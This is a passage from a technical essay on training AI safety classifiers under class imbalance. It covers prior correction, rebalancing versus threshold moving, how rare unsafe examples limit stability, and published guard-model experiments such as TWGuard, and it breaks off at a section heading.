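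The ρ in the formula has to be the effective training share, after any weights. A dataset that is 25% unsafe, with a weight of 3 on unsafe examples, has an effective share of 50%. Using the effective share also helps avoid correcting twice for the same imbalance. Undersampling to a 50% share and then applying logit adjustment for the original imbalance would multiply the odds by 9,999 twice. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) shows a milder case on a 100-category image dataset. Adding balanced sampling to logit adjustment cut accuracy on the common categories from 62.4% to 48.7%, and overall accuracy also fell.

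The correction matters most when someone reads the scores as probabilities. Kiermayer (2021), in *Modeling Surrender Risk in Life Insurance*, found that resampling improved F1 for predicting which customers would cancel their policies but badly biased the predicted probabilities. An insurer that used those probabilities to decide how much capital to set aside would hold the wrong amount. A safety team would make a similar mistake if it added up uncorrected scores to estimate how much misuse occurs.

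#### When sampling depends on more than the class

King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of the whole population. The patients differ from the sample both in having cancer and in having sought medical care, and the model can't separate these two differences.

In training data for safety classifiers, red-teamers or language models often write the unsafe examples and ordinary users write the benign ones. The model can then learn to recognise red-teamers' style, so its likelihood ratio reflects who wrote an example as well as whether it is unsafe. Adjusting the scores by a constant won't correct this.

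Filtering benign examples unevenly changes how the classifier ranks texts. Suppose a builder keeps every benign text that contains a word like "toxin", because such texts are hard to classify, but only 1% of the other benign texts. Training then multiplies the odds that the classifier assigns to a text being unsafe by 100 for texts without the keyword, but leaves the odds for texts with it unchanged. Texts without the keyword therefore move up the ranking relative to those with it. If the builder recorded the sampling rates, they can easily correct this by multiplying each text's odds by the rate at which they kept benign texts like it. Without those records, the distortion is hard to remove.

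Logit adjustment assumes that each class looks the same in training and in testing. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) objects that a few examples give only a rough picture of a class, even when they are sampled at random from it. A few dozen unsafe examples may miss most of the ways in which people ask for something harmful.

### When rebalancing changes the ranking

Rebalancing has the same effect as moving the threshold when four conditions hold: the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, data is plentiful, training runs until the loss stops falling, and sampling depends only on the class. It then multiplies every item's predicted odds by the same number, so the ranking of items, the AUROC and the recall at any given false-positive rate stay the same. In practice, classifiers fail to meet these conditions in several ways.

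**The model is too simple.** A linear probe draws a flat boundary through the space of activations. If the true boundary curves, the probe must make errors, and the class weights influence where. King and Zeng note that prior correction does slightly worse than reweighting the sample to match the population when the model has the wrong form and the sample is large. Because the two methods differ, the class balance must affect more than the intercept.

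Equal classes may not give the best ranking. Logistic regression is most sensitive to examples with scores near 0.5. Full balancing gives those scores to items with an average chance of being unsafe, but an operator who can tolerate few false alarms cares about items with a far higher chance. A smaller weight on the unsafe class, matched to the operator's threshold, may fit those items better.

**Regularisation can keep a model from learning the rare class.** It adds a penalty for large coefficients. When unsafe examples make up a tiny part of the average loss, this penalty can outweigh the reduction in loss from learning them. Decision trees show an extreme form of this. Elkan found that class balance should have little effect on how a tree grows but a large effect on pruning, the step that removes branches with too little support. If one class is rare, C4.5, a standard algorithm, often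 prunes the tree to a single node that labels everything as the common class. Rebalancing prevents this, but so does turning pruning off.

**There are few unsafe examples.** King and Zeng show that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events in finite samples. In a simple case with one input, the intercept is off by about (ρ − 0.5) / (*n*ρ(1 − ρ)), where *n* is the number of examples. When ρ is small, this is roughly −0.5 divided by the number of unsafe examples. With ten unsafe examples, the log-odds are therefore too low by about 0.05, whether there are thousands or millions of benign examples. Resampling does not fix the shortage of unsafe examples because it adds no new ones.

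Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out what weights do when a linear classifier has a limited amount of data. They studied retraining only the last layer of a network, which is close to training a probe. Their theory assumes that each class forms a round Gaussian cloud and that training minimises squared error. If δ is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples, the weight that makes the two error rates equal is

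*w* = (1−ρ)/ρ + [(1−ρ)/ρ − 1] × δ / (2ρ − δ)

The first term is the usual inverse-frequency weight, and the second is the extra weight needed because data is limited. In one of the paper's examples, 20% of the training data belongs to the rare class and δ is 0.2. The usual weight is 4, but equalizing the error rates requires a weight of 7.

The formula works only if δ is less than 2ρ, which means the number of unsafe examples must be more than half the number of dimensions. A probe that reads 4,096 activations would need more than 2,048 unsafe examples. With fewer, no weight is large enough to make the error rates equal.

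Moving the threshold can always achieve this. The table applies Stromberg and colleagues' formulas to the same example, with the two class centres four standard deviations apart. In the second row, the unweighted model's threshold is set so that its two error rates match.

| Training | Rare items missed | Common items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No weights, default threshold | 9.4% | 1.7% |
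| No weights, threshold moved | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Weight of 7 on the rare class | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Undersampling to equal numbers | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Rebalancing makes the ranking worse in this example. Heavy weights make the fit depend on the chance features of a few examples, and undersampling discards 75% of the common class. With unlimited data, the last three rows would be identical. The example favours the unweighted model because a linear boundary is exactly right for two round clouds of points. Weights could still help where a linear boundary is wrong.

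### Why weights can fade in large networks

Importance weights determine which training examples take priority when a model can't get them all right. A large network can often fit its whole training set, so it doesn't have to make that trade-off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested what effect the weights have in that case.

In one experiment, networks learned to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each, with class weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), this effect had gone. Networks trained with different class weights gave matching labels about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

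The reason lies in how cross-entropy behaves once the model has every training example right. Let *m* be an example's margin, the log-odds that the model gives to the correct label. For a large margin the loss is about e^(−*m*), and a weight of *w* turns it into

*w* × e^(−*m*) = e^(−(*m* − log *w*))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 256, or about 5.5. The network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its outputs, so margins grow without limit and a fixed reduction of 5.5 matters less and less. In linear models, the boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. Its position depends on where the examples are, so weighting or duplicating them doesn't change it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of this for deep networks.

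Undersampling still has an effect, because it removes examples that determine the decision boundary. When Byrd and Lipton trained on fewer images of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss did not reverse this.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large coefficients, preserved some of the class weights' effect by stopping the outputs from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not preserve it. However, a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found that L2 did not restore the effect when the classes were imbalanced. Relying on L2 is also awkward because the strength of the class weights then depends on a setting that builders choose for other reasons.

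Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. The most extreme class weights took more than 100 epochs to lose their influence, and people usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four. A guard model trained for a few epochs therefore probably still responds to class weights. A much larger model may fit a small dataset sooner, however, so a builder can check by training with two different weights and comparing the scores.

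Fading weights also undermine prior correction. If the builder weighted the classes to 50% but the network has stopped responding to the weights, ρ = 0.5 is the wrong value for the formula. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) proposes correcting with the model's own average output instead of the class counts. This raised the accuracy of a range of existing image classifiers by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points. Fitting a recalibration on labelled traffic solves the same problem more directly.

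Weights can still help before training ends. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits from each other by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it had made balanced progress on all three separations by step 70.

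Their simplified mathematical model explains the order. If common classes have *R* times as many examples as rare ones, the network learns to tell common classes apart about √*R* times sooner. Weights proportional to the inverse square root of class frequency equalize the speeds, and the network reaches the same end point with or without weights. This result matters most for classifiers that name the type of harm. A classifier with only two classes has a single distinction to learn, so it has no order to correct.

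### Smoothed weights and the benign clamp

A classifier with many rare categories shows what can go wrong with full inverse-frequency weights. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, trained gradient-boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) to sort user sessions on an AI service into a benign class and eight types of attack. The data came from a simulator, and about 1.5% of the training sessions carried an attack label. The weight for class *k* was

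*w*ₖ = (*N* / (*K* × *n*ₖ))^γ

where *N* is the total number of sessions, *K* = 9 is the number of classes and *n*ₖ is the number of sessions in class *k*. Setting γ = 1 gives plain inverse-frequency weights. Lee used γ = ½, partly because the labels contained errors and a huge weight on a handful of sessions would teach the model those errors.

Lee then added a "benign clamp", which keeps the benign weight at or above the largest weight of any attack class. The clamp is meant to prevent the false alarms that occur under plain inverse-frequency weights, where a benign session has so little influence that the model stops learning what normal use looks like and flags anything unusual. When over 98% of sessions are benign, those false alarms fall mostly on paying customers.

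This table is based on Lee's illustrative class counts, in which 985,000 of a million sessions are benign and 700 belong to the rarest attack class.

| Weighting | Weight of a benign session | Weight of a session in the rarest attack class | Attacks' share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Inverse frequency | 0.11 | 158.7 | 89% |
| Square root only | 0.34 | 12.6 | 25% |
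| Square root and clamp | 12.6 | 12.6 | 0.9% |

The clamp reverses the rebalancing, leaving attacks with a smaller share of the total weight than they had without weighting. Rarer attacks still gain weight relative to more common ones, but no attack type gains weight relative to the benign class. A session from the most common attack type, bot farms, has a weight of 5.2, only 41% of a benign session's weight, so training penalizes a missed bot-farm session less than a false alarm.

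Much of the failure that worries Lee also comes from where thresholds are set. Inverse-frequency weights multiply the odds of the rarest attack, relative to benign use, by about 1,400. Dividing each class's probability by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1 would remove that inflation without retraining. The clamp is useful only for problems this correction can't fix, such as trees that fit benign behaviour badly because benign sessions hardly affected them. Lee calls the clamp a heuristic and leaves its theoretical basis to future work.

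A model that ranks examples well can still have low F1 scores if the decision rule is wrong. The model ranked distillation (copying a model by collecting its answers) and jailbreaking well, with AUPRCs of 0.79 and 0.88. But when the system chose the most probable class, it almost never chose either, and their F1 scores were 0.00 and 0.01. Lee attributes this to the large benign majority, and the clamp must have added to it by lowering the odds of most attacks further. Giving each class its own threshold, and accepting "benign" only above a high minimum probability, raised the average F1 over all nine classes from 0.295 to 0.489 with the same trained model.

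## Accuracy and stability after rebalancing: the measurements

Two classifiers trained on different samples of the same traffic will disagree about some items. If an operator retrains every month and the disagreements are large, the set of flagged items will change even when the traffic and the threshold stay the same. Rebalancing can't reduce this instability much, because most of it comes from having few unsafe examples.

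### How the number of unsafe examples limits stability

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved this for logistic regression. The classical theory holds the share of rare examples fixed as the dataset grows. The variance of an estimated coefficient, which measures how much it changes from sample to sample, then falls in proportion to the total number of examples. Wang let the share approach zero while the number of rare examples, *n*₁, kept growing. In that case:

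variance of a coefficient ≈ *V* / *n*₁

*V* depends on the inputs and the true coefficients but not on the size of the dataset. Wang checked the result by simulating datasets with one input and measuring how far the estimated coefficient was from the true one.

| Training examples | Average number of rare examples | Mean squared error of the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.027 |
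| 100,000 | 80 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 160 | 0.0067 |

The dataset grew a thousandfold, but the error fell only about ninefold, close to the eightfold rise in rare examples.

A simple case shows why. Suppose training has to estimate how much higher some input is, on average, in unsafe texts than in benign ones. If the input has variance σ² in both classes and there are *r* benign examples for each unsafe one, then:

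variance of the estimated difference = σ²/*n*₁ + σ²/(*r* × *n*₁) = (σ²/*n*₁) × (1 + 1/*r*)

Adding benign examples shrinks only the second term. The factor 1 + 1/*r* is familiar from case-control studies in epidemiology, which compare each person who has a disease with *r* people who don't. This factor applies when the input barely separates the classes. The last column below applies Wang's general formula to a more useful input, whose average is one standard deviation higher in unsafe texts.

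| Benign examples per unsafe one | Variance relative to unlimited benign data, weak input | The same, useful input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.2 |

With the useful input, the most informative benign examples are the few that resemble unsafe ones, and random undersampling discards most of them. Even so, a builder who keeps 20 benign examples per unsafe one loses little. In another of Wang's simulations, about 400 of the 100,000 examples were rare. Keeping a tenth of the common class, or about 25 common examples per rare one, gave almost the same error as keeping all of it. Keeping equal numbers of common and rare examples made the estimates noticeably worse.

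Undersampling shifts the intercept, so these results assume that the builder applies prior correction afterwards. The alternative is to weight each remaining benign example more heavily to make up for the dropped ones. Wang proved that this weighting is never more stable than training without weights and correcting the intercept, and it is usually less stable.

Repeating unsafe examples adds no information and can do harm. Wang analysed a scheme that uses each rare example once and then adds a random number of further copies, λ on average. Even after weights undo the change in class balance, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + λ/(1 + λ)², which peaks at 1.25 when each example appears twice on average. The variance rises because some examples randomly get more copies, and so more influence, than others. Making the same number of copies of each example would avoid this.

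Equal classes do make sense when computing is the only limit. *Optimal Downsampling for Imbalanced Classification with Generalized Linear Models* (Chen, Blanchet and colleagues, 2024) extends Wang's undersampling result to a wider family of models and looks for the best sampling rate for a fixed amount of computing. It minimizes the variance multiplied by the share of the data that remains after undersampling. With the simple factor above, this product is proportional to (1 + 1/*r*) × (1 + *r*), which is smallest at *r* = 1. But the calculation assumes that a builder can use the computing saved on benign examples to train on more unsafe ones. A safety team has usually used every unsafe example it has, so it can easily add only benign ones.

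Wang's theorem applies to logistic regression when the model has the right form, the number of inputs is fixed, and the number of rare examples grows. A probe with thousands of activations as inputs and only a few hundred unsafe training texts is far from those conditions, and so is a guard model with billions of parameters. Wang conjectures that the conclusions hold for rare-event data in general, but experiments are needed to test whether they hold for safety classifiers.

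### Averaging several undersampled models

An undersampled model also depends on which benign examples the builder kept. To reduce this dependence, the builder can draw *K* different samples of benign examples, train one model on each sample together with all the unsafe examples, and average the models' scores. If the samples don't overlap, the variance factor in the simple case becomes 1 + 1/(*K* × *r*). Twenty models, each trained with one benign example per unsafe one, therefore have a factor of 1.05, the same as a single model trained with twenty benign examples per unsafe one. The average is no more stable than one model trained on the same data, so it is mainly useful when a builder wants balanced training sets for some other reason. Averaging can't reduce the error that comes from the unsafe examples, because every model uses the same ones.

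*Prediction model for rare events in longitudinal follow-up and resampling methods* (Berthe, Druilhet and Léger, 2023) used logistic regression to predict muscle injuries in a French professional football team. The dataset was small, and players finished about 25 matches uninjured for each injury. Randomly dropping 30% of the uninjured cases gave an average AUROC of 0.75 over 15 repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.063. Averaging 20 such models in each repetition raised the mean slightly to 0.77 and reduced the standard deviation to 0.005.

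The small standard deviation reflects only the randomness of the sampling. All 15 repetitions used the same test season, which had 16 injuries and roughly 400 uninjured appearances. With those counts, a standard formula gives the AUROC a standard error of about 0.07. The averaged model would give nearly the same result if rerun on that season, but its result on another season could be quite different. A safety team that reports the spread over several training runs on one small test set has the same problem.

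### A learning curve from 12 to 115 rare examples

Removing some rare examples is the most direct way to test whether a classifier has too few of them. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (Altman, 2026) did this with detectors that search heart tracings for a pattern caused by an extra electrical pathway in the heart. The pattern appears in 142 of 66,951 recordings. The detectors were gradient-boosted trees that gave each positive example a weight of 464.6, so the two classes had about equal total weight.

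Altman trained each detector on 10% to 100% of the 115 positives available for training, kept the number of negatives fixed, and repeated each step with eight random seeds. Detectors were scored by average precision, an estimate of AUPRC; random scores would give about 0.002. The best detector's average precision rose from 0.317 with 12 positives to 0.715 with 115. Going from 90% to 100% of the positives, about 12 more recordings, still added 0.027 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.033). Giving positives nearly 465 times the weight of negatives had not made up for the missing examples.

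Results were also much less stable with few positives. With 12 positives, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.092, so one unlucky draw could make a sound method look poor. With 115, the standard deviation was zero because every seed selected all 115 recordings, but a new set of 115 patients would give a different result.

A second detector, which used different features of the signal, improved with more positives only up to a point. Its score rose from 0.230 to about 0.59 with 70% of the positives, then levelled off, possibly because of the features rather than the amount of data. Altman also tried five times to improve the system with more varied inputs or a different kind of model. None of the attempts gave a clear gain, and adding the detector least correlated with the others made the results significantly worse.

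The shape of the learning curve is more reliable than its height, because Altman chose the detectors' input features using recordings that were also used to score them. Average precision fell by 0.11 to 0.13 for two related models when their features were chosen without those recordings. On a final test with 14 unseen positives, the combined system scored 0.595, with an interval from 0.346 to 0.854.

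### Rebalancing compared with moving the threshold

Most measurements of how rebalancing affects accuracy use tabular data, such as bank or medical records, and predate today's guard models. The largest of these comparisons, *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (Elor and Averbuch-Elor, 2022), tested random oversampling, SMOTE and three SMOTE variants with seven kinds of classifier on 73 datasets, repeating each experiment seven times with different seeds and data splits.

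Oversampling improved AUROC for the weaker classifiers, including decision trees and small neural networks. It did not improve XGBoost or CatBoost, the two strongest, and CatBoost without any balancing had the highest average AUROC. For F1, the result depended on the threshold:

- With the threshold fixed at 0.5, oversampling helped every classifier considerably, but the SMOTE methods were not significantly better than simply repeating examples.
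- When the researchers chose the threshold on validation data, oversampling helped only small neural networks and support vector machines. The support vector machines gave only yes-or-no answers, so they had no threshold to move.

This fits the theory that rebalancing and threshold changes have the same effect on a model flexible enough to learn the true probabilities. Elor and Averbuch-Elor recommend moving the threshold because it is simpler and takes less computation. Oversampling also made the predicted probabilities worse overall, lowering the loss on rare examples but raising it by more on common ones.

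They also found a reason why earlier studies had favoured SMOTE. Some earlier studies had chosen SMOTE's settings, such as how many synthetic examples to make, by picking those that did best on the test data. Trying many settings and reporting the best makes almost any method look useful. When the researchers did the same, every SMOTE method looked considerably better than no balancing, but much of this advantage disappeared when they picked the settings on separate validation data.

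A low threshold can't fully replace rebalancing if rebalancing improves the ranking, but it can just as easily damage the ranking. *Evaluating resampling methods on a real-life highly imbalanced online credit card payments* (2022) reports these changes for CatBoost, relative to training on the original data:

| Method | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random undersampling | −18% | −84% | +757% | +57% |
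| Random oversampling | −27% | −75% | +481% | +96% |
| SMOTE | −64% | −92% | +623% | −16% |

AUPRC fell under all three methods, so recall or F1 alone is a poor basis for choosing random undersampling or oversampling. Recall can't exceed 100%, so a rise of 757% means the original model caught less than 12% of the rare class. Its threshold was probably far too high for the task, and lowering it would have raised recall without making the ranking worse.

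More recent work reaches a similar conclusion about rebalancing in general, except when the imbalance is extreme. In *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024) compared ten existing strategies, including generative models, and two new variants of SMOTE on 13 datasets. Training without rebalancing was competitive on most of them. When they removed rare examples to make the imbalance much worse, one of their new variants was among the best methods. Safety classifiers are closer to this second case, although the study used tables of numbers rather than text.

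Sakho and colleagues also explain two weaknesses of SMOTE. With the usual setting of *K* = 5 neighbours, a synthetic point's distance from the real example it started from is of order (*K*/*n*)^(1/*d*), where *n* is the number of rare examples and *d* the number of input dimensions, so synthetic points become near-copies of real ones as *n* grows. Synthetic points are also scarce at the edge of the region the rare class occupies, where unusual unsafe texts would lie.

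In a space with thousands of dimensions, such as the activations that a probe reads, the formula's value shrinks so slowly that near-copies may be less of a problem than synthetic points that land in the wrong class. Berthe and colleagues found misplaced points even with only a few input variables. SMOTE used isolated injuries to create synthetic injuries among the uninjured cases, and it reduced AUROC from 0.72 to 0.62.

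### TWGuard at two training shares

The TWGuard experiments provide the clearest published comparison of guard models trained with different shares of unsafe examples. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B on their Taiwanese data, once with 7.18% unsafe examples and once with equal numbers of unsafe and benign examples. A third run had nearly equal classes but left out the unsafe prompts written by a language model. They tested all three models on the same 665 prompts, of which the error rates imply 133 were unsafe and 532 benign.

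| | 7.18% unsafe | 50% unsafe | 49.6% unsafe, no synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 16,267 | 2,336 | 1,078 |
| Recall | 0.940 (125 of 133) | 0.962 (128 of 133) | 0.977 (130 of 133) |
| False-positive rate | 0.002 (1 of 532) | 0.009 (5 of 532) | 0.017 (9 of 532) |
| Precision on the test set | 0.992 | 0.962 | 0.935 |
| AUPRC | 0.970 | 0.950 | 0.952 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that a training share closer to real use helps the model avoid false alarms. The first two false-positive rates differ almost fivefold, but the counts behind them are one false alarm and five. The rates' 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.005% to 1.0% for the first and from 0.3% to 2.2% for the second. If the two models were equally prone to false alarms, a split at least this uneven would occur 13% or 22% of the time, depending on whether both models raised the same false alarm. The difference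 in recall is three prompts.

The difference would matter a great deal if it were real. On traffic where 1% of prompts are unsafe, the measured rates give these precisions:

| Training share | Precision at a 1% base rate | Range from the interval for the false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.18% unsafe | 83% | 48% to 99% |
| 50% unsafe | 51% | 31% to 76% |

The two models' precisions differ by only three percentage points on the test set, because a fifth of its prompts are unsafe. If 1% of prompts were unsafe, the precisions would differ by 32 points, but the ranges overlap so much that the test can't establish which model is better.

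Even a real difference might not come from the training share. Both training sets contain about 1,168 unsafe prompts, so the balanced run is an undersampling experiment that dropped 92% of the benign prompts, from about 15,100 to 1,168. That change could have raised the false-positive rate in several ways:

- Balancing multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 13, and the guard flags a prompt whenever "unsafe" is its more likely verdict. A stricter threshold could undo this.
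- The balanced model saw far fewer kinds of benign prompt, so it had less chance to learn which harmless ones look suspicious.
- With 32 examples per update, one pass through the data gives about 508 updates for the larger set and 73 for the balanced one. If both runs made a single pass, the balanced model also had much less training.

The drop in AUPRC from 0.970 to 0.950 suggests that the ranking got slightly worse too. But with 133 unsafe prompts, a few benign prompts with very high scores could explain the drop. Chu and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the unsafe share of the training data by keeping every benign prompt and giving each unsafe one a weight of 13.

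The third run gives stronger evidence that something raised the false-positive rate, since a split of nine false alarms against one would occur by chance only about 1% to 2% of the time. But that run had fewer than half as many unsafe prompts as the first as well as a different balance, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the training share either. The guard still reached a recall of 0.977 at a false-positive rate below 2% with only about 1,000 examples.

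### Six strategies on five classifiers

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared more strategies on a larger dataset. Its classifiers detect responses that comply with malicious requests. The dataset has 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven open-weight models, and a language-model judge labelled 3.66% of the pairs harmful.

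The team reports that ordinary fine-tuning did not work well at this imbalance, so it tried six strategies on each classifier: ordinary cross-entropy, a weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss. Oversampling and undersampling raised the harmful share to 20% rather than 50%. This table shows the strategy the team chose for each classifier and the results on test data.

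| Classifier | Chosen strategy | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.683 | 0.644 | 0.755 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 0.646 | 0.613 | 0.751 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Weighted loss | 0.885 | 0.749 | 0.876 |
| WildGuard 7B | Oversampling | 0.685 | 0.576 | 0.759 |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.715 |

No strategy was best everywhere, and one classifier did best without any rebalancing, despite the team's general finding about ordinary fine-tuning. The paper gives scores only for the chosen strategies. The others may have been almost as good, so the table is not a reliable guide to which strategy suits which classifier. Llama Guard's high AUPRC, for instance, may have little to do with its weighted loss.

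Some of the choices of strategy could also have been due to chance. Mishra and colleagues chose the strategy with the highest recall on validation data, and used F1 to decide between strategies whose recall was within 0.02. The validation set had 5,236 pairs, of which about 190 were harmful, so a difference of 0.02 in recall is about four harmful pairs. With that many harmful pairs, the standard error of a recall near 0.75 is about 0.03. Comparing strategies on the same pairs removes some of this noise, but a new validation set might well have led to different choices.

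The selection rule also favours recall over precision. At a fixed threshold, a strategy can win by raising all the scores, even if it ranks responses no better. A rule based on AUPRC, or on recall at a chosen false-positive rate, would compare the rankings directly. Ordinary cross-entropy won for DeBERTa-v3 even though the selection rule favours recall, which is some evidence that rebalancing is not always necessary at this level of imbalance.

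Undersampling was never the winning method. To reach a 20% harmful share, it kept about 4,400 of the 28,600 benign training pairs, or four for each harmful pair. Wang's results suggest that this moderately reduces stability, but without the losing methods' scores, we can't tell whether that is why undersampling lost.

### Training without labels

Rebalancing requires labels, since a builder has to know which examples are unsafe before changing their number or weight. Some methods try to do without labels by extracting what a language model already represents about whether a statement is true. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how imbalance affects these methods. One task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on unlabelled sets that were 50%,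 99% or 100% safe.

One of the methods, contrast-consistent search, shows why balance might matter. It pairs the question of whether a sequence is suspicious with the answers "Yes" and "No", and records the model's activations for each. It subtracts the average activation for each answer, so that a probe won't just learn to recognise the words, then trains the probe to give the two versions confident and opposite scores. In a balanced set, "Yes" is right about half the time. If every sequence is safe, "No" is always right, so subtracting the averages should also remove the information about which answer is true.

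No method trained on sets that were 99% or 100% safe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained instead on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on the commands with Llama 3.1 70B. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it reached only 0.67, while contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 after balanced training. A few labels from an unrelated task were therefore more useful than unlabelled examples of the real task, but only with the larger model.

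These figures slightly overstate how well the probes trained without labels perform. Such training doesn't establish which end of a probe's scale means "true", so the researchers picked whichever direction gave the higher AUROC, which an operator without labels could not do.

On solutions to school mathematics problems, two kinds of unlabelled probe did much worse when trained only on correct solutions than when trained on a balanced set, but as well or better when trained only on incorrect solutions. Canavan and colleagues call the difference surprising, because subtracting the averages should cause the same problem in both cases.

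They suggest that a builder could label the training set roughly with a weak classifier and resample it using those labels, but they did not test this. At low base rates, the resampled set would still be far from balanced. In the running example, only 0.9% of the exchanges the classifier flags are unsafe, so a training set split evenly between flagged and passed exchanges would be less than 0.5% unsafe.

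## Splitting by harm category, population or type of benign text

Splitting makes a shortage of unsafe examples worse. If a builder has 1,000 unsafe examples and trains a separate detector for each of 20 kinds of harm, each detector gets 50 examples on average. By Wang's result for logistic regression, each detector's coefficients then have about 20 times the variance of those in a single model trained on all 1,000 examples. Splitting can still be worthwhile if the groups differ enough.

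### What a builder can split, and how

Builders can divide the unsafe class by harm category, such as fraud, self-harm and chemical weapons. They can divide the benign class into everyday text and near-misses, which are harmless but share vocabulary with harmful requests. A question about how fire investigators detect accelerants is a near-miss. A population split divides all traffic by language, product or type of user, so each group contains both unsafe and benign items.

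| What the builder splits | Separate models | One model with several outputs | One model with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm category | A detector for each harm | A score for each harm | A threshold for each harm's score |
| Type of benign text | One detector for unsafe against everyday text, another for unsafe against near-misses | Scores for "unsafe", "near-miss" and "everyday" | Possible only by topic, such as a higher threshold for chemistry |
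| Population | A detector for each language or product | Shared layers with an output for each language or product | A threshold for each language or product |

How a classifier can be split depends on what the operator knows before scoring an item. The operator usually knows the language and the product, so it can use the threshold set for them. It doesn't know the harm category, so the model has to score every category. It also doesn't know whether a text is a real request for help with harm or a benign text that resembles one, so it can't apply a separate threshold to the benign texts. Raising the threshold for all chemistry texts would wrongly flag fewer chemistry students' questions but also let more chemical weapons requests through.

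Using a separate model for each harm also takes more compute than using a separate model for each language, because every item has to pass through all the models instead of just one. Running 20 guard models on every item takes 20 times as much compute as running one, while a single model with 20 outputs takes about as much as a model with one output.

A detector for one harm treats other harms as benign. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic classifier that is meant to detect only help with chemical weapons. Its benign training data includes requests to build a bomb or create ransomware. Flagging such a request counts as a false positive, even though the operator may want it blocked.

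### When a separate model is worthwhile

A detector may have to learn how much a mention of money raises the log-odds that a text is unsafe. Suppose the true value varies between harm categories with a variance of τ². An estimate from one category's *n* unsafe examples is right on average but has a variance of about σ²/*n*, where σ² measures how noisy a single example is. An estimate pooled across all the categories has very little variance, but it ignores the differences between them, so its mean squared error for a typical category is about τ².

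A separate estimate is therefore better only if σ²/*n* is smaller than τ², which means *n* must be greater than σ²/τ².

The builder can also combine the two estimates. If the category's own estimate gets a weight of *w* and the pooled one gets 1 − *w*, then:

mean squared error = *w*² × σ²/*n* + (1 − *w*)² × τ²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

*w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)

Statisticians call this partial pooling. The table shows a hypothetical case with σ² = 10 and τ² = 0.25, where a separate estimate is more accurate than the pooled one only if it uses more than 40 unsafe examples.

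| | Fraud, 2,000 unsafe examples | Radiological weapons, 20 unsafe examples |
|---|---|---|
| Error of a separate estimate | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Error of the pooled estimate | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best weight on the category's own estimate | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Error with partial pooling | 0.0049 | 0.17 |

Compared with full pooling, estimating each category separately cuts the error for fraud by a factor of 50 but doubles it for radiological weapons. Partial pooling has a lower error than either method for both categories, though for fraud its improvement over the separate estimate is negligible.

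The calculation assumes the pooled estimate equals the average of the categories, but a model trained on all the unsafe examples is closer to the largest category. If nearly all the examples were about fraud, the pooled model would in effect be a fraud detector. Its expected error on radiological weapons would be about 2τ², or 0.50, because both categories differ from the average. Pooling would then be no better than a separate estimate from 20 examples, and the best weight would be one half.

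Most builders couldn't calculate this weight for a neural network, because they don't know σ² or τ². They can get a similar effect by sharing most of the model across groups and fitting a small part separately for each group, so that each group's examples have to determine only a few numbers. The smallest such part is a threshold, which is a single number.

Merging small categories is a cruder form of pooling. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) grouped a public list of 12 hazards into seven categories, partly because some hazards had too few public examples. It merged weapons with violence, and child sexual abuse material with other sexual content. It kept self-harm separate, even with only about 1,300 training examples, because self-harm's signals did not combine well with those of any other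 hazard.

Self-harm had the fewest examples of any category but was far from the hardest to detect. DistilBERT, a small language model that the team trained as a classifier with seven outputs, had an F1 of 0.67 on self-harm, 0.32 on non-violent crime and 0.31 on harmful advice. Llama Guard 3 8B, which had labelled the training data, was also weak on the last two categories. The team suspects that the cause is how these categories are defined rather than the size of the models. If so, more examples labelled using the same definitions would not help much.

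### One harm direction for many languages

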